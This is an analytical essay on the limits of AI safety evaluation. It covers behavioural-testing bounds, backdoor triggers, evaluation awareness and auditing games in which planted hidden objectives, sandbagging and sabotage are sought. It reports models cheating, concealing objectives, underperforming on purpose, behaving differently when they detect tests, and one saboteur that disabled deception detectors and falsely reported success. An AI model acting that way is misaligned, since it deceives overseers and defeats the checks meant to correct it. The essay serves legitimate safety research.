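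METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, from November 2026, agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September, describes the first model that the company placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI could therefore no longer argue that its model was too weak to do this, and had to rely on stronger safeguards.

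Defenders of safety cases expected this. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues list four arguments a developer can make: that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, that it would behave well even if it could do harm, and that credible AI advisers judge it safe. They thought developers would have to rely on the later arguments as models improved. A case can also state when it expires. Anthropic's first report on sabotage risk, which METR assessed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered future models only within a specified scope.

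An expiry date sets when the developer needs a new argument but doesn't supply one. In October, METR thought safeguards and alignment training were the weaker parts of Anthropic's case. Unless those safeguards and that training improve at least as fast as the models, an honest estimate of the risk has to rise. Anthropic's estimate did rise, from "very low" in February to "low" in August, which the company attributed to the cybersecurity incidents, according to SiliconANGLE. Publishing a change that made the company look worse is encouraging. But Anthropic kept using Model 2 at the higher rating, and a graded scale restrains a developer only if someone has decided in advance at which grade the developer must stop.

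## What tests from outside can establish

All four positions make some use of behavioural tests, but they differ on how much passing them shows. A failure is easy to interpret because it shows that the model can fail. When a model passes every test, the auditor has to infer from those results how it would behave on untested inputs. Mathematicians began working out the limits of this kind of inference in the 1950s.

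### Moore's sealed machines

In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore studied sealed machines that have a finite number of states and that read and output one symbol at a time. An experiment consists of feeding a finite set of input sequences to one machine or to several identical copies of it. Moore proved that for any machine and any such experiment, some other machine would give the same results, although a further experiment could tell the two apart.

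If the longest sequence in the experiment had 500 symbols, another machine could imitate the tested machine for 500 steps, counting as it goes, and then do something else. The experimenter's record would fit both machines. Glanville's puzzle about the box that turns 1 into 3 illustrates much the same problem. But Moore's imitator needs extra states to count, so someone who knows the maximum number of states may be able to rule it out.

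A device could read a stream of 0s and 1s and show a green light after each bit, but show a red light when it has received a secret 20-bit code. Each correct bit moves it one step forward, and a wrong bit sends it back to the start. It needs 21 states, one for each number of correct bits from 0 to 20. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible codes. A tester who tries 10,000 of them has less than a 1% chance of seeing the red light, and trying them all at one code per second takes about 12 days.

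Suppose the tester tries them all, resetting the device before each, and sees only green. If the tester also knows that the device has at most 21 states, these results prove that it can never show red. The shortest route from the start to any state doesn't pass through the same state twice, so it takes at most 20 steps, and the tester has already taken every route of that length. A device with 22 states could have a 21-bit code, which the same tests would miss. The proof therefore depends on knowing a limit on the number of states, and the testing time doubles with every extra state the limit allows. For a 40-bit code, testing would take about 35,000 years.

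Moore gave a method for identifying a machine from outside and proved that the problem is inherently exponential, as the computer scientist Fritz Vaandrager recounts in a 2017 article, partly reproduced in D'Souza's *Model Learning* (2020). In 1987, Dana Angluin found a much faster method, but it relies on a teacher who can tell the learner whether a guess is right and, if it isn't, supply an input that shows the error. For the device with the secret code, that input is the code, so the teacher would have to find it for the learner. In practice, testers replace the teacher with a finite set of tests. Vaandrager notes that they can then never be sure of the result unless they assume a limit on the number of states.

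The approach works well on small machines. Researchers learned the behaviour of several European bank cards with 855 to 1,696 queries each, and the resulting models had four to eight states. Others built a Lego robot to press the keys of a card reader for internet banking. The four-state model they learned revealed a security flaw, and a three-state model of the newer version showed that the manufacturer had removed it.

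Worst cases are also rare among machines picked at random. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Automata, experiments with* states that no procedure can identify every machine when the number of states is unknown, but that a large share of them can still be identified. A tester may know that a machine with a million states, two possible inputs and two possible outputs started in one of two states. Finding out which one could take 999,999 steps, but by the encyclopedia's formula, about eight are enough for almost all machines of that size. The rarity of worst cases offers little reassurance if someone has hidden a trigger on purpose, because they can choose a worst case. Whether ordinary training ever produces one is an empirical question.

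In Moore's terms, a language model's state is the text it has received so far. Because that text has a maximum length, the number of states is finite, but it is far too large to help a tester. Auditors can therefore only make weaker statements, such as claim A, about how often the model fails.

### How much 10,000 clean tests can show

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of the notes that a hospital sends it. The chance that it passes n tests, drawn at random from those notes, is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). That is less than 5% once pn is more than 3. So after n tests without a failure, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n:

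| Tests without a failure | Limit on the failure rate | Failures in a billion uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The "95%" means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, a test record with no failures would come up less than one time in 20. The 10,000 tests can't rule out 300,000 failures, but they don't show that the model fails that often. A single failure in testing raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so a hospital that found one missing allergy would need roughly 47,000 tests to support claim A instead of 30,000.

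This is a strong result for how little it requires. The auditor doesn't need to know how the model works, and the number of tests doesn't depend on how large the model is or how many different notes doctors could write. Moore's theorem doesn't contradict it, because a claim about a rate can be true even if the model does something terrible on a few inputs. With the secret-code device, 10,000 random tests show that random bits turn the light red less than 0.03% of the time, but this doesn't help if somebody has the code.

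The rule applies only if the tests are independent. If testers write 100 scenarios and paraphrase each one 100 times, they have 10,000 tests. But if the model treats all the paraphrases of a scenario alike, the testers learn only as much as they would from 100 tests, and the limit is 3% instead of 0.03%. The system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 (a document about the model's tests, released with it) describes one of Anthropic's 2025 test suites as many similar variants of just three scenarios, in which a model might commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes (quoted in Willison, 2025).

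Failures in use are not independent either. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a phrase that makes one copy fail will probably make the others fail too, and users can share the phrase. The rule still gives an upper bound on the average failure rate, but the failures may all happen in the same week.

The tests also have to be representative, drawn from the same mix of inputs as real use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives two examples of tests that aren't. Engineers might test a self-driving car on roads with very little snow and sell it to someone who lives where it snows all winter. Or developers might test a chatbot on mostly polite messages, although some users are abusive in nearly every message. In both cases the average over the tests could be accurate and still be of little use to those users. Inputs from someone trying to make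 a model misbehave are even less like a random draw, because that person can try a thousand phrasings and keep the one that works.

### Triggers that tests rarely meet

Srivastava's mathematics shows how bad the mismatch can get. It compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on certain inputs, the triggers. A tester who doesn't know which of the two models is on the bench runs it on randomly chosen test inputs and then estimates the average harm it would do in deployment. However cleverly the tester makes this estimate, the expected error for at least one of the two models is no smaller than

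(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

The symbols mean the following:

- ε is the probability that a test input is a trigger (or an upper limit on it).
- δ is the probability that an input in deployment is a trigger (or a lower limit on it).
- L is how much more harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, the unsafe model does on a trigger than on other inputs.
- m is the number of tests.

The factor (1 − ε)^m is the chance that none of the tests contains a trigger. In that case both models produce the same record, so the tester cannot detect the difference between their risks in deployment, which is δL.

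If triggers make up one in a million test inputs and one in a hundred deployment inputs, and L = 1, then 100,000 tests have about a 90% chance of containing no trigger. Srivastava's formula then gives a minimum error of 0.0025 × 0.905, or about 0.0023. If the safe model does no harm, the true risk is either 0 or 0.01. A tester who sees no trigger and estimates 0.005 is wrong by 0.005 either way, so the real minimum is about twice the one Srivastava proves.

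Although the error is only 0.0023, the unsafe model in this example has about a 90% chance of passing 100,000 tests and then fails 10 million times in a billion uses. If the tests had been representative, 100,000 clean results would have limited the failures to about 30,000. Solving the 3/n rule for n shows that the tester would need about 3 million random queries to have a 95% chance of meeting at least one trigger.

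Choosing each question in the light of earlier answers helps a great deal with accidental gaps, because an engineer who thinks of snow can go and drive in it. Srivastava proves that it doesn't help if the triggers are scattered with no pattern. But that construction makes triggers just as rare in deployment as in any test, so the risk is only about one in a million. To make triggers rare for the tester and common in deployment, whatever the tester asks, Srivastava uses cryptography, supposing that only somebody with a secret key can produce them. This describes deliberate sabotage by someone who also controls what the model receives. Srivastava says that these are worst cases, and that the bounds don't imply that ordinary trained models behave like this.

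A more hopeful theorem covers white-box access. Suppose a probe reads the model's activations and reports whether a trigger is present. Its quality, γ, is the share of triggers it catches plus the share of other inputs it correctly passes, minus 1. A perfect probe has γ = 1, and a coin toss has γ = 0. Srivastava gives a number of samples that is enough to estimate the deployment risk to within r, with a probability of at most η of a larger error:

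m = 18/(γ²r²) × ln(12/η)

Srivastava presents this as an argument for looking inside the model, but the theorem assumes that a working probe already exists, and getting one is the hard part. It also lets the tester draw samples from deployment, which the black-box tester wasn't allowed to do. With the same access, a black-box tester in this example would have a 95% chance of meeting a trigger within 300 inputs. For a probe with γ = 0.9, the formula requires about 4.9 million samples to estimate the risk to within 0.005.

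The theorem's correction for the probe's mistakes also goes wrong when triggers are rare. If 1% of inputs are triggers, each with a loss of 1, and the probe is right 90% of the time, the correction puts the average loss on triggers at about 0.09 instead of 1. So the theorem is weak evidence that white-box access beats black-box access. The paper does establish that evaluating a model depends heavily on seeing the inputs it will really get, which is a good reason to keep monitoring it after release.

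### A floor but no ceiling

Even a tester who tries the right inputs may be unable to tell how the model processes them. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes both the model and the tester by which inputs each can tell apart.

Suppose a model reads medical scans that show no disease, early disease or advanced disease. Its examiner can tell healthy scans from diseased ones but can't tell early disease from advanced. If the model can't tell a healthy scan from a diseased one, it has to give the same answer to both, so an examiner who tests it on that pair will find that one answer is wrong. But if the model can tell early disease from advanced, it can still answer "diseased" to both, and the examiner will never find out that it could have given a more specific answer.

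Passing therefore sets a minimum on what a model can distinguish, but no maximum. Further questions don't help if the model keeps answering as before, because the limit is in what the examiner can see. Mahran also proves that, for this purpose, no test that the examiner can grade is better than sending an input and accepting any reply that looks identical to it. A program that copies its input passes this test without any skill in medicine, so passing shows only that a model can draw certain distinctions, which are necessary for an ability but not sufficient.

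Failures are also hard to interpret, because a model that fails may be weak or may be holding back. An auditor who treated every failure on Mahran's test as concealment would wrongly accuse every model that was simply weak, and would miss a strong model that passed by answering exactly at the examiner's level. Mahran therefore recommends also testing any concealment detector on models that really are weak.

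This matters most for the claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Mahran concludes that a safety case that bases this claim on behavioural tests alone has to assume the model is cooperating. METR could not put an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities, and said it would need more hard tasks to do so by capability testing alone. Harder tasks would show more of what the model can do, but they would set an upper limit only if the model failed them while trying to pass.

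All this concerns what is possible in principle. Mahran doesn't show that any real model can imitate a weaker one perfectly, which would require knowing how the weaker model behaves and never slipping. Some evidence suggests that real imitations are fragile. In experiments Mahran discusses, Tice and colleagues told models to underperform, then added random noise to their weights. Scores rose in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark, probably because the noise disrupted the underperformance before it disrupted the ability. But an auditor needs access to the weights to do this, so it is not a test from outside.

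A second examiner helps only if they can distinguish cases that the first cannot. Suppose the first can only tell healthy scans from diseased ones, and the second can only tell advanced disease from everything else. Together they can sort the scans into healthy, early disease and advanced disease, which neither could do alone. A third examiner who can only tell healthy scans from diseased ones adds nothing, and neither does asking the same AI judge again.

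The same condition applies to internal evidence. A probe is worth adding if it separates cases that look alike in the model's text. But a probe that gives the same reading for two different internal states can't show that the model treats them as the same. If a model might shape its own reasoning or answers, Mahran advises comparing them with something the model can't influence, such as a log it has no permission to write to.

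Ashby described a useful way to simplify a machine, in which an observer merges several states into one. He calls the smaller machine a homomorphism of the original if its own states and inputs are still enough to predict what it does next. Testers do something similar when they sort a model's behaviour into "harmless" and "harmful". Merging the 20 states of the secret-code device that show green doesn't meet Ashby's condition, because the same input nearly always leads from green to green but very occasionally leads to red. The merge still seems natural, and over 10,000 tests the result will probably look like a machine that always stays green. To make the simplified machine predictable, the tester would have to separate the state with 19 correct bits from the rest, then the one with 18, and so on back to the start, but a tester who has never seen red has no reason to do this.

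### When a model can tell that it is being tested

These results are relevant to current language models because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell tests from real use. If a model also behaves differently in the two, signs of real use act as a trigger that is rare in tests and common after deployment.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use when asked to. Each model got up to five yes/no questions about each of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The paper reports AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The scores ran from 0.76, for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI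 scored higher than that company's older ones.

These numbers depend partly on the method. Li and colleagues found that a question that works well for one model can work badly for another, and that transcripts written by Claude models looked more like real use to every judge. The trend is still fairly clear. In 2025, Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 0.83 across nine models, and *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that even the best of those did worse than a simple human baseline. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

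A model that can answer a question about tests won't necessarily think of the question unprompted. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the share of cases in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training. The absence of such a mention is not good evidence that a model hasn't considered whether it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) covers six models, and in all of them a linear probe could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using activations alone, with an AUROC above 0.7. According to the summary *Evaluation Awareness*, in about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural suite, Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Mythos Preview was considering whether it was in a test.

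The latest figures are for Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the model's audit transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript, and a judge gives a 6 or higher only if the model's internal states connect the idea of a test to a concrete choice it makes. This definition is stricter than the one behind the 29%, so these figures shouldn't be compared with it.

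As cheema points out, Anthropic doesn't say how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, which is what an auditor most needs to know. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If it did, evaluation awareness would not distort the test results. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, finds that a model can recognise a test without acting differently because of it.

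There is some evidence that newer models behave differently when they are told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two Anthropic models in an environment that tempts them to cheat on a task. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls the results very tentative, but a nearly fivefold drop is large enough to take seriously. *Xeno-Interpretability* describes a related result, in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being tested and more when researchers removed that reasoning.

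Li and colleagues note that a model might also behave worse in a test because it concludes that nothing there has real consequences. This is not very reassuring, because a supposed simulation can turn out to be connected to the internet, as it was in Anthropic's January incident.

If a model recognises some tests but not all, the 3/n rule still gives a limit on its failure rate, but a higher one. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests, mistakes 20% of real conversations for tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it thinks it is being tested. An AUROC of 0.89 is consistent with roughly these figures. If the model fails at a rate r when it thinks a conversation is real, testers will see failures at a rate of 0.2r and users will see them at 0.8r. The rate in real use is four times the rate in tests, so 10,000 tests without a failure limit failures to 1.2 million in a billion uses instead of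 300,000. If the model recognised 99% of tests and mistook only 1% of real conversations for them, the factor would be 99. If it recognised every test, no number of tests without a failure would give a limit.

Developers have started to treat this as a practical problem. Anthropic withheld the full results of its three-scenario suite for Claude Haiku 4.5 because it didn't trust the suite to represent real situations of that kind, given how often the model wrote that it was in a test. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic lists as one limitation of its argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

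How much this weakens a safety claim depends on whether testers can use real conditions. The hospital can run its model on real notes, through the same software that doctors use, so little distinguishes a test from normal use, and 30,000 clean tests can support claim A as before. Claim B, that the model has no hidden objective, covers situations such as a real opportunity to disable the company's monitoring. Developers can't give a model that opportunity without taking the risk they are trying to measure, so they must use imitations, and each new generation of models has so far been better at spotting them.

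## What auditors found in models with planted faults

Developers can deliberately give a model a hidden objective and see whether auditors find it. The results are the most direct evidence on whether access to a model's internals reveals what outside tests miss.

### How an auditing game works

In an auditing game, a red team trains a fault into a model, and a blue team that doesn't know what the fault is tries to find it with specified access and limited time. Researchers call the faulty model a "model organism" because they study it in place of the models they worry about, as biologists study mice in place of people. The red team knows what the fault is, so it can check the blue team's answer, whereas an auditor who finds nothing in an ordinary model can't tell whether it had a fault.

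Researchers also use these games to compare tools. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) explains that they commonly judge a tool by its "uplift", which is how much better an auditor does with the tool than without it. Uplift doesn't measure false alarms, and several of the best-known games include only faulty models, so a blue team would lose nothing in those games by suspecting everything.

### Activations or training data

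Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, had dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, asking for tips and recommending bottled water too often. All of these habits came from one objective, which was to do whatever the model expected the scoring program used in its training to reward. They planted this objective partly with documents describing it, then trained the model to conceal it.

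*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) recounts an exercise in which three of four auditing teams found the objective planted in a model. Some of the successful work used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can try to label. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that asking a model directly never revealed its planted loyalty under realistic conditions.

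Internal access helped, but the auditors' success also depended heavily on the training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the interpretability tools that won earlier rounds did so by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour to the data that had caused it. An auditor with the weights but no training data couldn't have traced it that far.

People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic therefore gave the same model to an AI agent that could chat with it, use interpretability tools and search its training data. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea, and when Anthropic ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Interpretability and data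 search were both important to the agents' success. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so the rates may overstate its ability.

In a later experiment in May 2026, Anthropic took away the training data and gave the auditor a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns activations into English sentences. The auditor found the objective in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% when it had only other interpretability tools. The activations therefore contained usable information about the objective. Anthropic withheld the training data because, in a real model, the data responsible for a fault might be extremely rare, or there might be no particular data to find.

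If someone has poisoned the training data, however, that data may be the best place to look. Lamerton and Roger trained three sizes of the open model Qwen to encourage violence or sabotage that would benefit a particular politician, but only when the user already held suitably extreme views. In those conversations the models did so about 70% of the time, and otherwise they behaved normally. Five kinds of black-box test found nothing unless the tester knew the politician's name. Telling testers what kind of user set off the behaviour didn't help. Even with the politician's name, no test succeeded in more than 17% of attempts.

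An AI monitor that read samples of the training conversations could pick out poisoned ones even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though at that level it also flagged more of the harmless conversations. Lamerton and Roger compared testing the model from outside with reading its training data, so their result doesn't show whether reading activations would have worked better.

### Better questions and better tools

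AuditBench is a much larger collection of planted faults. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They combined two methods of teaching each behaviour with two methods of training the model not to confess it, which gave 56 models. Before the training against confession, models taught with documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and models taught with example conversations on about 9%. The stronger method of training against confession cut these rates to about 2% and 1%.

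The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It had up to ten guesses after each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The success rate rose most, to 58.0%, when a second AI model wrote varied prompts and fed them to the target as raw text, without the usual markers for user and assistant. The rate was also above 50% when the second model gave similar help with starting the target's replies, or with getting the target to write the user's next message.

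Internal tools did worse. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. One tool, which pushed the activations towards honesty, lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%, because the altered models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time investigating them.

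This counts against the view that auditors need to look inside. But the best "black-box" tools in these tests could do things that an ordinary chat window doesn't allow, and success rates also depended on how the agent used each tool's output. Sheshadri and colleagues found a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool produced the right clue but the agent didn't benefit. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder gave a good clue by picking out features about the input and output formats of competition problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Agents offered raw text completion without a helper didn't use it at all in two thirds of runs.

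Which tool works also varies a lot from fault to fault. Some models were hostile to AI regulation. On one of them, the agent exposed this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Tests using helper-written prompts without internal access reached 15, so internal access wasn't essential even here. Another fault was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. No internal tool helped with that one, but when the agent made the model write users' messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then posed as such a user and found the fault in up to 15 of 16 attempts.

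A more capable agent might learn much more from the internal tools, so AuditBench is better evidence of how well a small model from 2025 can audit than of what activations can reveal.

### Harmless models that looked guilty

Every model in AuditBench has a planted fault, so the benchmark can't show how often its agent would accuse a harmless one. The UK AI Security Institute and its collaborators tested this in a game about sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on tests. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe five models that the red team gave the names of trees:

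- Cedar imitated a much smaller model on most tasks unless its input began with a secret string.
- Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, and only when the list of tools had its usual four-space indentation.
- Baobab was harmless but used too many double negatives, a habit the red team also gave Oak.
- Maple was harmless but sometimes switched languages while reasoning.
- Yew was a harmless small model, padded with layers that did nothing so that it looked larger.

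The blue team had the weights and 160 person-hours. In the first phase it could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes on the activations, but could not train the models. To win, it had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for both sandbagging models and 50% or less for the harmless ones. It gave 93% to Oak, one of the sandbagging models, but only 25% to Cedar, the other, and more than 90% to all three harmless models. The team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Taylor and colleagues think the scoring rules probably led the team to exaggerate its confidence, but its ranking was also bad, since it rated Cedar less likely to be sandbagging than any of the harmless models.

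Some of the reasons for suspicion were very weak. An AI tool for reading transcripts flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on a science test and suggested that the model might have aimed for a score so close to 50%. The team suspected Yew because it performed worse than they expected from a model of its apparent size, though Yew was doing as well as it could.

A deception probe gave high readings on Cedar across many tasks. But double negatives also set it off, which made its readings on Baobab misleading, and the blue team didn't trust it enough to rely on it. So the team had internal evidence against Cedar in the first phase, but no good way to tell it from the probe's mistakes. This is much the same problem as AuditBench's tool-to-agent gap, with people in place of the agent.

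In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer to a test question raised its scores sharply, and the team increased its estimate for Cedar to 96%. The team also narrowly cleared Maple. However, the same training improved Baobab's science score by ten points, so the team still judged it faulty. The team had no time to train Yew, or to train Oak on the hacking challenges. Its estimate for Oak fell to 49%, which left the team right about two of the five models. When researchers later trained Oak on one hacking example, Oak's score rose by 35 points, so the team would probably have caught it with more time.

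Further training, which needs access to the weights but no understanding of them, was the most useful technique in this game. It also restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, though it didn't reliably distinguish them from harmless ones. Restoring performance may be enough for an auditor who mainly wants to know how dangerous a model's abilities are. Taylor and colleagues warn that models with a planted password may be easier to unlock than a model whose sandbagging wasn't planted.

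### Saboteurs who don't hide

Outside tests work much better when the model isn't trying to hide anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. When someone asked one saboteur to repair a crashing safety monitor, it made the functions that detect deception return nothing and reported that the service was fixed.

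Petri, an AI agent that puts models through many test scenarios, produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who normally audits Anthropic's models before release then identified all five models correctly within two hours. Petri alone flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but this was lost when it summarised thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. Treutlein and colleagues didn't train the saboteurs to hide from audits, and they say that models able to recognise tests might evade this audit. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that an automated auditor's results can also depend on the background material it gets.

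| Game | What the auditors could use | Success rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Interpretability tools, among others | 3 of 4 teams | Not measured |
| Same model, Anthropic's agents | Chat, interpretability, training data | 13% singly, 42% pooled | Not measured |
| Same model, Anthropic's later test | Activations in English, no training data | 12–15% | Not measured |
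| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat only | 35.5% | Not measured |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat and the best outside tool | 58.0% | Not measured |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat and internal tools, on the models where they helped most | 46.9% on average | Not measured |
| Taylor and colleagues, phase one | Transcripts, prompts, probes | 1 of 2 models | 3 of 3 models |
| Taylor and colleagues, phase two | Further training as well | 1 of 2 models | 2 of 3 models |
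| Treutlein and colleagues | Automated scenarios and a human reader | 3 of 3 models | 0 of 2 models |
| Lamerton and Roger | Outside tests, without the politician's name | 0% | 0% |

The rows are not a ranking, because some faults are much harder to detect than others. Open sabotage, for example, is far easier to catch than a loyalty that appears only with certain users.

### Audits of released models

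Anthropic now runs automated audits on the models it releases. One of its auditing agents found 7 of 10 planted behaviours in trials and also helped assess Claude 4. In the models' system cards, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 got its best results up to then on the automated behavioural audit, and describes Mythos 5.1 as a slight step backwards on misaligned behaviour. These scores are useful for comparing models, but nobody can tell from them what share of a released model's faults the audit found, because the total number of faults is unknown.

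*Section 4a*, part of an outside summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that interpretability tools regularly found signs of rule-breaking and concealment while the model was doing something forbidden, even when its written reasoning showed none. In one case the model cheated on a training task, and Anthropic's natural language autoencoder indicated that it was thinking about how to avoid detection. Nobody planted these faults, so they are better evidence that examining a model's internals is useful than most of the games with planted faults. But the model was already misbehaving when the tools found these signs, and detecting that is easier than finding an objective it has never acted on. Anthropic's auditors found no coherent misaligned goals, which could mean that there were none or that the auditors missed them.

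### From planted faults to natural ones

A planted fault may be unusually easy to find, because the red team typically trains a finished model intensively on one narrow thing, which can leave obvious traces in the activations. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. The researchers planted three harmless quirks in small models, one of which was mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

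Activation oracles led an AI investigator to the right quirk 41.1% of the time on average. When a second model had learned the quirk by imitating the first, the rate fell to 16.3%. It was 10.8% when Szablewski and colleagues had worked the quirk into the data for one of the model's ordinary training stages, which is probably closest to how a natural fault would arise. The best results also generally required comparing the model with a clean copy, which may not exist if a fault develops during the model's original training.

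In other ways, planted faults can be harder to find than natural ones. The institute's red team trained Cedar to underperform without reasoning about it, whereas a model that sandbagged because of its own plans might write them down in its chain of thought. The team also deliberately gave the harmless models confusing habits. Careless planting can also damage a model. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained 80 published models more gently to follow the same hidden rules. The more of its general ability a model recovered, the more one interpretability tool improved at revealing its rule. Careless planting can therefore make that tool look worse than it is. Because a success rate on planted faults can overstate or understate the rate on natural ones, there is no simple way to convert one into the other.

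Auditors in most games also know, or strongly suspect, that there is something to find. AuditBench's agent had to name a hidden behaviour and couldn't answer that the model had none. In some studies, investigators have even more help. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes two models with planted objectives, such as promoting an invented dessert brand. Suppressing certain internal features cut the planted behaviour from 100% to zero, but the researchers found those features by studying transcripts in which the models were already showing the behaviour.

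### What a game would have to show

These games already support some narrow claims. Treutlein and colleagues' experiment makes it reasonable to believe that Anthropic's audit would notice a current Claude model that was openly sabotaging the company. Claim B, that a model has no hidden objective at all, needs much more evidence, because it depends on how likely a search would be to find such an objective if one existed.

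Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% probability that a model has a hidden objective, and uses a method that finds such objectives 42% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 0.58, which lowers the probability only to about 6%. With a method that finds them 15% of the time, it falls to 8.6%. To bring the probability down to 0.1%, the method would have to miss fewer than about 1 hidden objective in 110. By the 3/n rule, auditors would have to find about 330 planted objectives in a row to show such a low miss rate with 95% confidence. The objectives would also have to be different, since finding 330 versions of the same one would prove much less. AuditBench has 14 kinds of fault, and many of them, such as flattery, are closer to habits than to objectives.

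The game would also need harmless models with odd habits, and blue teams that don't know which models are faulty. The faulty models should be about as capable as the ones auditors will examine in practice, and as good at recognising tests. The red team should plant objectives in many ways, including through ordinary reinforcement learning. If auditors' success rate stayed high regardless of the method, it would be reasonable to expect them to catch most objectives that arise without being planted. So far, Szablewski and colleagues have found that the rate changes a great deal with the training method.

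Developers could partly avoid the problem of planting by using faults they came across by accident. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and Anthropic traced this to its training data with the help of a natural language autoencoder. A company could give auditors a saved copy of such a model without telling them about the fault, and count how often they find it. This would be a good test of the audit, but it could include only faults that somebody had noticed, and the hidden objectives that matter most for claim B may be ones that nobody ever notices.

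## Whether internal measurements identify a mechanism

Auditors have found planted objectives with the help of activations, but a tool can lead to the right answer without showing how the model works. Ashby pointed out that two networks of relays (electrically operated switches) can be wired differently and still respond identically, so an observer can't work out a sealed machine's wiring from its behaviour alone. An auditor with the weights knows every connection in a language model and so doesn't have this problem. But the auditor wants a much shorter description of what the connections do, such as "this part checks whether the user is a tester". If many short descriptions fit the model equally well, the auditor can't tell which is right, just as the observer can't tell how the sealed machine is wired.

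### What the main tools measure

A probe can show that a model's activations contain some information, but the model may never use it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that apparently responded to human emotions. They had checked so many places that some matched by chance. Similarly, a simple probe on a language model with random weights, which has learned nothing, had some success at telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. Random weights scramble the words of a review without erasing them, so the probe itself can probably learn to spot words like "terrible".

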